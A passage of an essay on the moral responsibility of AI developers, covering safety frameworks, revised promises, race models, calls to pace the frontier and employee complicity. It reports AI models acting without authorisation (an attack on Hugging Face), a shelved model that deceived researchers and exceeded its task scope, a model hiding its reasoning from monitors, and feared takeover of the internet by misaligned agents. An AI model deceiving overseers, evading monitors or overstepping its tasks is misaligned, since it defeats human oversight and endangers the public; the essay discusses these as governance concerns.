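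Goodin's later book *Reasons for Welfare* (1988) adds a reason not to leave developers in sole charge. He argues that people are open to exploitation when they have less power than someone else, need something that person controls, cannot get it elsewhere, and depend on that person's discretion. The public's dependence on AI developers for protection comes close to meeting all four conditions. If Goodin is right, a developer should use its safeguards well and also help bring them under checks it does not control, such as inspections by a public body.

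### The toolmaker's objection

A company that makes kitchen knives isn't to blame when a customer stabs someone. A developer could say the same when a criminal uses its model to break into a bank. The criminal chose to commit the crime, and many other customers used the same model to write harmless software.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained the intuition behind this objection in *Causation in the Law* (1959). When a person freely and deliberately causes harm, people usually trace the harm back to that choice and no further. Hart and Honoré also recognised exceptions, including cases where somebody had a duty to guard against that kind of act. A bank that leaves its vault open, for example, is partly at fault if a thief takes its depositors' money.

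Holding a product's maker partly responsible for its misuse does not make the misuser less responsible. In 1982 somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, an American painkiller, and seven people died. Almost nobody blamed its maker, Johnson & Johnson, for the murders. But the company controlled the supply and the packaging, so it recalled about 31 million bottles and introduced seals that showed whether anyone had opened them. The poisoner's guilt would not have excused the company for leaving the bottles on the shelves.

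Misuse remains the maker's concern when it is predictable, when the harm could be grave, and when the maker can prevent much of it while leaving honest customers most of what they want. Knife makers don't meet the last condition, because any knife that cuts food can also cut people. AI developers can make a model that explains how vaccines work but refuses to help someone spread a virus. These requests are sometimes hard to tell apart, and filters will inconvenience some honest biologists, but that inconvenience is minor if the alternative is a real chance of a pandemic.

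The comparison with knives also fits hosted models poorly, because a knife-maker's work ends with the sale, while the developer's own computers carry out each user's request. The developer is more like a locksmith who opens a door for a customer and should first ask whose house it is. The knife comparison fits downloadable models better, since users run them on their own machines.

Some harms involve no misuser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could cause harm either because a malicious user directed it or because it took harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI points out that the danger of unauthorised action arises during internal development as well as after release. Nobody at OpenAI told its models to attack Hugging Face, so the toolmaker's objection is no defence for the company in that case.

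### What it means to cross a safety line

A safety line is a stated limit that a developer, a regulator or the public thinks nobody should cross without specified protections. Developers usually define their lines by what a model can do. Under the rules OpenAI applied to Astra, a model has a "Critical" level of hacking skill if it can discover new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing every stage. OpenAI would break the rules by continuing without the safeguards required at that level, not by reaching it.

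Evidence that a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold may arrive late. OpenAI concluded on August 7 that Astra might be at the Critical level and tightened its monitoring then, before confirming the level on September 1. It was right not to wait, because a developer that waits for certainty could be running a dangerous model without protection in the meantime.

A developer can also get past a safety threshold by revising it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that automates research, so that it is met if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation is the likely cause. A steady pace doesn't meet it, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace may well continue rather than accelerate. That is a fair argument, but AI might already be doing most of the research at that point, and many people would have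 expected such a threshold to detect that.

### Three companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that sets out such lines.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered by thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research and loss of control |
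| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | Management, advised by an internal safety group; the board can overrule it | An internal governance body |
| If rivals lack protections | Promises to delay only in certain situations | May lower its requirements, on stated conditions | Notes that its security measures work fully only if others adopt them |

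Anthropic has changed its promises the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's safety goals are now public targets rather than "hard commitments".

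In exchange, Anthropic promises to publish a report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether their benefits justify the risk. At least 200 employees must receive the full text. Outside experts must review a report if it covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The trust, an independent body that oversees the company's public mission, can also request a review. Most developers explain less to the public, but Anthropic's chief executive and one officer normally make the final decision.

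OpenAI made its main changes in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule already measured the risk remaining after safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI classifies models by their abilities and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Under either version, a model that is too dangerous without safeguards could be acceptable with them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises the new structure as more sensible but objects that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

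OpenAI also stopped treating political persuasion as a tracked danger in 2025 and said it would address the issue through its terms of service. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote separately in 2026 to meet legal duties, includes "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers. The law may require a developer to return to a subject it has dropped from its voluntary policy.

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024, and the changes have mostly added detail. The latest version (2026) sets "critical capability levels" at which models could cause severe harm without extra protection. It also has lower "tracked" levels, described in an update to Google DeepMind (2025). In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes these levels and a higher security standard, but finds the new section on governance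 thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

People outside a company may not even know who is applying its framework. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

All three companies also refer to their competitors. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 version, Google said that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms,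 Google still acknowledges in the current version that its security measures have their full benefit only if they are adopted across the industry.

Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close rivals have strong protections and it has not yet matched them. It makes no such promise in a close race against careless rivals, which is when the public is in most danger. An April 2026 revision added that Anthropic may pause in other cases too, and the policy says it would "strongly consider" this, but that does not commit it to pausing. A promise that leaves out the most dangerous case is a poor last safeguard, whether or not a rival's carelessness can excuse a company.

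### Can a developer take back a promise to the public?

Scanlon holds that if you deliberately assure someone that you will do something, knowing that they want this assurance, you must do it unless they release you. A safety framework looks like an assurance of this kind. A company that publishes one tells people that it won't cross certain lines, and some of them may act on what it says. For example, a researcher may take a job there, or a legislator may decide that a new law can wait.

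If a company's safety framework is a promise, the company can't release itself from it. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a king is not subject to his own laws because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". The same applies to a company that can rewrite its own safety policy. But the public can't release the company either, because no body can accept the promise, or agree to change it, on behalf of everyone it affects.

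Developers can reply that they never promised to keep the same rules forever. Anthropic says it always intended its policy to be a "living document", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all 12 company policies it compared explain how they will be updated. Some changes also make people safer. Anthropic's first policy, for example, would be a poor guide to the dangers of 2026.

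That reply justifies changes that respond to better evidence, but it does not justify every change that weakens a promise. A company that wants to keep the public's confidence could announce any weaker rule months before it takes effect, give its reasons, and keep applying the old rule to models it has already begun to test. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it publishes a record of them. But it may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

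*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite of its policy as an excuse to weaken their own. Both points are reasonable, and withdrawing a promise openly is much better than breaking it in secret. But withdrawing a promise doesn't remove any duty the company had before making it. If Anthropic must contain its models because it made them and controls them, rewriting the policy changes only what the public can expect Anthropic to do about that duty.

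### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and many people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On September 28, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers, and acted outside the scope of its tasks.

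This is good evidence that a leading developer can withhold a valuable product in the middle of a race. It also shows why that power matters, since customers could not have tested the model before its release and a rival could not have stopped the release. If OpenAI's managers had decided that the deception was tolerable, most people would have learned of it only by using the model or being harmed by it.

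The decision deserves some credit, but it was probably a duty rather than generosity. A carmaker that finds faulty brakes in its new model has to keep it off the road, however much the delay costs. The AI model's reported faults also lay outside the three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised the framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) for covering only specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. Here the company acted on broader concerns, which suggests that a developer's good judgement can make up for gaps in its written rules. However, people outside the company had to rely on that judgement.

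Withholding a model from the public doesn't make it harmless, because staff can still run it. OpenAI appeared to recognise this when it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the same day. The paper argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, as in aviation. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

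### Releasing a hacking model to some people first

A developer can also release a model while keeping its most dangerous abilities from most users. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. It withheld the model from the general public but gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so they could repair weaknesses before attackers had comparable tools.

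OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, connects the company's new approach to the attack on Hugging Face. Before the release, OpenAI said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version was limited to defensive work, such as checking code for weaknesses, and would not create attacks. Members of a trusted-user programme were to get fuller access later. The same article says Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors, so monitoring may become less reliable just as the model's abilities make it more necessary.

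This approach is useful only if defenders use the delay well. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which advanced AI can give defenders an advantage before attackers have the same abilities. Defenders seem to be using it. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the core of its operating system in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations are slow to update.

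Restrictions also hurt honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for an attack and slow or stop it, even when the work has nothing to do with security. Commercial filters had already delayed Hugging Face's investigation in July.

A developer that restricts a model owes something to the people it excludes as well as to those it protects. It should give victims of an attack a fast way to get help, and choose its trusted users by how much harm an attack on them could do rather than by what they can pay. A regional hospital may need a strong defensive tool more than a bank that already employs hundreds of security specialists. If only large companies get early access, attackers may turn to smaller ones.

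### Open weights

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission's systems in October.

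People who oppose open weights can find support in this report. A developer can close an attacker's account on a model it hosts, but it cannot control a downloaded copy. Attackers can also remove the refusals developers train into a model. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The NCSC also made points that favour openness. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following good practice. Its reference to illegal resellers suggests that keeping weights secret doesn't keep every criminal away from a model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open models should measure the models' marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond what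 closed models and existing tools already create. By that standard, an open model that helps someone guess a weak password adds little risk.

But attackers can become more dangerous without learning anything new, for example by trying more targets in the same time. The NCSC found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, and David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* adds that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent makes a mistake, while a defender's agent could shut down a hospital's network. So giving both sides the same model does not necessarily help them equally.

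Defenders of openness also worry about power. If a handful of companies control all the most capable models, they can decide who gets the best protection, what questions scientists may ask, and which countries lose access in a political dispute. Open weights give users independence because nobody can take the weights back, but that same permanence makes them dangerous. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model without its developer's permission. Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of domination supports the worry about power, since a company with sole control over essential safeguards has a great deal of unchecked power.

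However, publishing the most dangerous models is a poor way to limit that power. Running them takes large numbers of expensive chips, so a government or a criminal organisation could often make better use of the models than an ordinary citizen. Public oversight would limit developers' power without giving these models to attackers. Publishing models that add little to existing dangers is much easier to justify, and such models are enough for many of the purposes that defenders of openness care about, including the analysis Hugging Face carried out in July.

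For models in between, a developer can wait, because it can publish weights later but can't withdraw them. If a model is good at hacking, a delay gives people time to repair their software. A delay is less useful if a model could help someone design a pathogen, because nobody can update the human immune system the way they update software. The developer of such a model might do better to keep it from acquiring the ability. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in 2025 by removing texts related to biological weapons from a model's training data. The model still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, and its other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a developer would have to test for that before publishing the weights.

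## Does it excuse a company or an employee that others would build it anyway?

In 1973 the English philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has a family to support and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go ahead without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will speed the work up.

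The colleague is using two arguments that AI developers and their staff also use. The first is the no-difference argument, that refusing is pointless because the harm will happen anyway. The second is the careful-builder argument, that George should take the job because he would do less damage in it than whoever would take it instead. Someone who relies only on the no-difference argument can admit that the work is harmful. The careful-builder argument needs more evidence because anyone who relies on it is making the bolder claim that they make the world safer by doing the work.

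### When refusing would change nothing

Jonathan Glover took the no-difference argument seriously in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He thought people should judge acts largely by their results. He distrusted a principle he found in the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that lies may rule the world as long as they don't rule it through me. He worried that someone who lives by this principle may care more about their own moral purity than about the victims.

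But Glover thought that people accept the argument too easily. A refusal can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. People also tend to treat a small harm as no harm. Glover imagines a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each eats one villager's lunch. The following week, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit has still done the harm of taking one whole lunch, because he has done a hundredth of that harm to each of 100 people.

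Derek Parfit built on this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each press a button that raises the current in a thousand machines by an amount too small for any victim to feel. The victims end up in agony, though none of them would have noticed the difference if one torturer had not pressed his button. Parfit holds that the torturers still act wrongly.

Developers resemble the bandits and the torturers when each adds a little to the speed of the whole field. But one company might be able to cause a catastrophe by itself, and another of Parfit's cases fits that better. X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If this excused them both, nobody would have wronged him. Parfit answers that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a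 set of acts that together harm someone. The set includes only the acts of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, so it excludes those of an unarmed passer-by.

This suggests how to measure the risk a developer imposes when a rival would have built the same system. If the developers together form the kind of group Parfit describes, we should compare what they did with a world in which they all held back, where the risk from their systems is close to zero.

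The developers' excuses also depend on each other. Company A builds because company B would anyway, and B reasons the same way about A. Each is right about the other, but A can't treat B's determination to build as a given when A's own determination helps cause it.

If someone else would build the capability whatever a company or employee did, refusing to build it would save nobody. Even then, few people would accept that excuse from a hired killer whose client had a second killer waiting. The killer's position would be different if he had taken the job intending to miss on purpose.

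### A careful builder and a careless rival

Anthropic is the clearest example of the careful-builder argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that the company's founders expected a careful developer to lower the total risk from AI, because other companies would copy its safety methods and compete with it for conscientious staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterward.

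Whether a careful company lowers the risk depends on what would happen without it. In a hypothetical case, a firm can build a system with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If it stops, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival builds a similar system with a 12 percent risk. Stopping then leaves a risk of 0.9 × 12, or 10.8 percent, so building looks better. In a world of eight billion people, the difference of 0.8 percentage points means 64 million fewer expected deaths if the firm builds.

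Now suppose the rival was hurrying partly because of the firm. Once the firm leaves, the rival takes more time and its risk falls to 11 percent. Stopping then leaves a risk of 9.9 percent, so the firm should stop. Stopping is the better choice whenever the rival's risk is below about 11.1 percent, but nobody can measure such risks to within a percentage point.

| Assumption | Risk if the firm builds | Risk if the firm stops |
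|---|---|---|
| The rival builds only if the firm stops, at 12% risk | 10% | 10.8% |
| The same, but the firm's exit lets the rival slow down, to 11% risk | 10% | 9.9% |
| The rival is 90% likely to build in either case, at 12% risk | 19.7% | 10.8% |

In the last row, both the firm and its rival may build. If the rival is equally likely to build whether or not the firm does, and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.108), or about 19.7 percent. This is probably closer to the real situation, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all kept building. For the argument to hold, the firm would have to show that its own system prevents the rival's or protects people from it. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. That is plausible for cyberattacks but much less certain for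 a system that has escaped control.

The firm also estimates both risks itself, and people who left one company to found a safer one will naturally think theirs is safer. If five developers each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google to build advanced AI safely. Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Each company presented itself as a safer alternative and became another competitor to the existing ones.

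Amodei admits to "a real tension here", because a leading company has more influence on the others but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve safety. If even the best safety practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement in safety does not make up for the racing.

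### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in a 2013 paper, "Racing to the Precipice". Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

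Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. The follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, where *s* is the leader's level. This is worth doing if

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of only *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 gives 20 percent. Anthropic's promise to delay its AI models when it is clearly ahead, but not in a close race against careless rivals, largely matches the model's predictions.

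We can also use the model to work out when leaving the race would help. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with the same enmity. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so the risk is 80 percent. If the leader drops out, the second team is 0.4 ahead of the third and can be more careful, so the risk falls to 20 percent. But if the capabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, the leader's departure raises the risk from 20 to 80 percent. A company far ahead may therefore have a good reason to stay. Companies complain most about competition when the race is close, but that is also when a leader's departure can greatly reduce the risk.

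Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can more information about capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how many precautions it must drop to catch up. Outside inspectors might therefore do more good by publishing each company's precautions than its progress.

The real race has no single finishing line, and a disaster could come from a team that is losing. Enmity can also change, and if it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a lead of 0.1 would be enough for full safety. American developers often justify their speed by citing the danger of a Chinese victory, which amounts to claiming that enmity is high. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China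 continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what a lead would consist of, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. A developer that risks everyone's life to avoid a Chinese lead should be able to answer those questions.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were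 too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps, with different conditions:

- Each leading developer would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need government support, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems.
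- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

The third step could start with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Amodei thought this would be the easiest agreement to negotiate, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

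Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies backed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct, according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies to be in control. Two days after the essay, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The White House later supported embedded evaluators in an accord with the industry.

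Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, arguing that every company already has the responsibility and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. If he is right, competition excuses nobody, including Meta. Altman, who wants coordination, came close to the same conclusion when he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thinks the plan would help China, America's main rival. Yet officials in Beijing denounced it as fearmongering, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. Goertzel considers Amodei's worry sincere but mixed with self-interest. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

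Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also believes Amodei means what he says, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when he said it. He argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which could revise any part that got in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that supervisors are there because the law requires it and the government can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also wonders who would pay them, since anyone with the right skills could earn far more by joining the company they inspect.

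Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is hard to answer while a company can dismiss them. Anthropic's self-interest matters less, because a proposal can benefit its author and still make everyone safer. It is better to judge the company by what it gives up while it waits for the others. At the end of November Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training its next model, the longest stage of building one, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the reason was safety and security concerns. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Comparing 14 days with 60 gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic thinks it can exercise alone. Still, the delay in training shows that a leading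 developer can slow down for at least six weeks without an agreement, so competition doesn't excuse a developer that makes no such effort.

### Is there a duty to seek an agreement?

Someone who can't safely stop alone may still have to try to make stopping safe. Hobbes thought people without a government may do whatever they need to defend themselves, but only when peace is out of reach. His first law of nature is that everyone should seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it". A developer that uses the race as an excuse should accept the same condition.

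The American philosopher Virginia Held gave a more modern version of the idea in 1970. Three strangers find a man trapped and bleeding under a collapsed building. They could free him only by working together, but they can't agree on how, and he dies. Held argues that they can still be to blame for failing to form a group that could make a decision. AI developers have had years rather than minutes to do this, and they know each other well.

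The idea of an agreement isn't new to them. Alexander recounts that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, was already worried that an arms race would make companies neglect safety, and hoped they would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. There were fewer serious competitors then, so an agreement would probably have been easier.

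A duty to seek agreement would require more than speeches. A developer could publish the exact terms on which it would stop, such as halting training above a certain level if four named rivals accept the same limit and inspections. It would lose little by making this offer if the rivals refused, and refusing would embarrass them because they could no longer say that nobody else would stop. The developer could also ask governments for permission to make the agreement, or for a law that made it unnecessary. A company that campaigned against every binding limit could no longer use its inability to stop alone as an excuse.

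If honest efforts to make peace fail, Hobbes allows people to use "all helps and advantages of war". But he excuses only people who are defending themselves from one another, and much of the danger from AI falls on people who aren't in the race, such as the farmer in Malawi, who threatens no developer. A developer that has tried and failed to get an agreement can therefore use only the careful-builder argument, and would owe the farmer an honest version of its figures.

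### The scientists who stopped

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists warned him that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974 recombinant DNA techniques, which join genetic material from different organisms, were becoming easy enough for many laboratories to use.

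That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed this moratorium, although any of them could have argued that a competitor would get there first. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments with greater estimated danger and still prohibited the riskiest ones.

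The moratorium shows that researchers in a competitive field can hold back, but the biologists had several advantages that AI developers lack. Their pause lasted about eight months and did not affect most biology research. Most of the scientists worked at universities or public institutes, and a few government agencies paid for much of the research, so a laboratory that broke the agreement could have lost its funding. Berg himself wrote in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach with so many scientists working for companies. The fears also proved largely exaggerated, so the scientists never had to maintain the agreement while a real danger grew.

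The pause didn't bind everyone, either. The Soviet Union was setting up a vast secret biological weapons programme at about the same time, and later used genetic engineering in it. People who worry about China could cite this as evidence that a voluntary pause restrains only the honest. But if Western scientists had done the risky experiments in 1974, they would have added the risk of their own accidents without removing the Soviet danger. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private, and Karpf says much the same about AI executives.

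*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. In their letter, Berg and his colleagues also asked others to act, but they started by stopping their own experiments.

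### Many hands

Every employee of a company can use the replaceability excuse. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say, even in principle, who is responsible for the result. In the July intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, different people at OpenAI may have reduced the models' refusals, designed the enclosure, approved the test and watched the alarms, and each could point to someone else.

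Thompson would judge each person's responsibility by what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects holding only the person at the top responsible, because that person often knew little and controlled even less. He also rejects holding everyone equally responsible, because in practice no one is then held to account. He does not accept "someone else would have done the same" as a general excuse. An engineer who knowingly designed a weak enclosure is responsible for that, even if a colleague would have designed one just like it.

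Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000), arguing that people are answerable for a harm when they knowingly take part in the project that causes it, however little they change the outcome. He discusses the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when hundreds of British and American bombers set fire to the city. Dresden would still have burned if any one crew had stayed at home, so no crew could identify a death that its absence would have prevented. Kutz still holds each airman accountable, because each intended to do his part in what they did together.

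Under Kutz's principle, it is hard to work for a company without sharing responsibility for the harm it causes. A researcher who makes training faster is clearly taking part in building the system. A safety researcher is too, though less obviously, because a company can't sell a model that lies to its customers. But people take part in different ways, and Kutz doesn't think they all deserve the same response. A crew member who had spent years trying to get the Dresden raid called off would have a better answer to give the people of the city than one who had never thought about it.

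### Three arguments for leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw posts in which Coxon warned them not to underestimate the technology. Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable. These colleagues concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible, even if they thought there was a fair chance of everything spiralling out of control. According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving. That is good evidence that Coxon meant the warning, though it doesn't make the warning correct.

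Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). This is awkward for Amodei, who wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A company can believe that a safe method exists without having found it, but then whether it stops depends on how long it is willing to keep looking.

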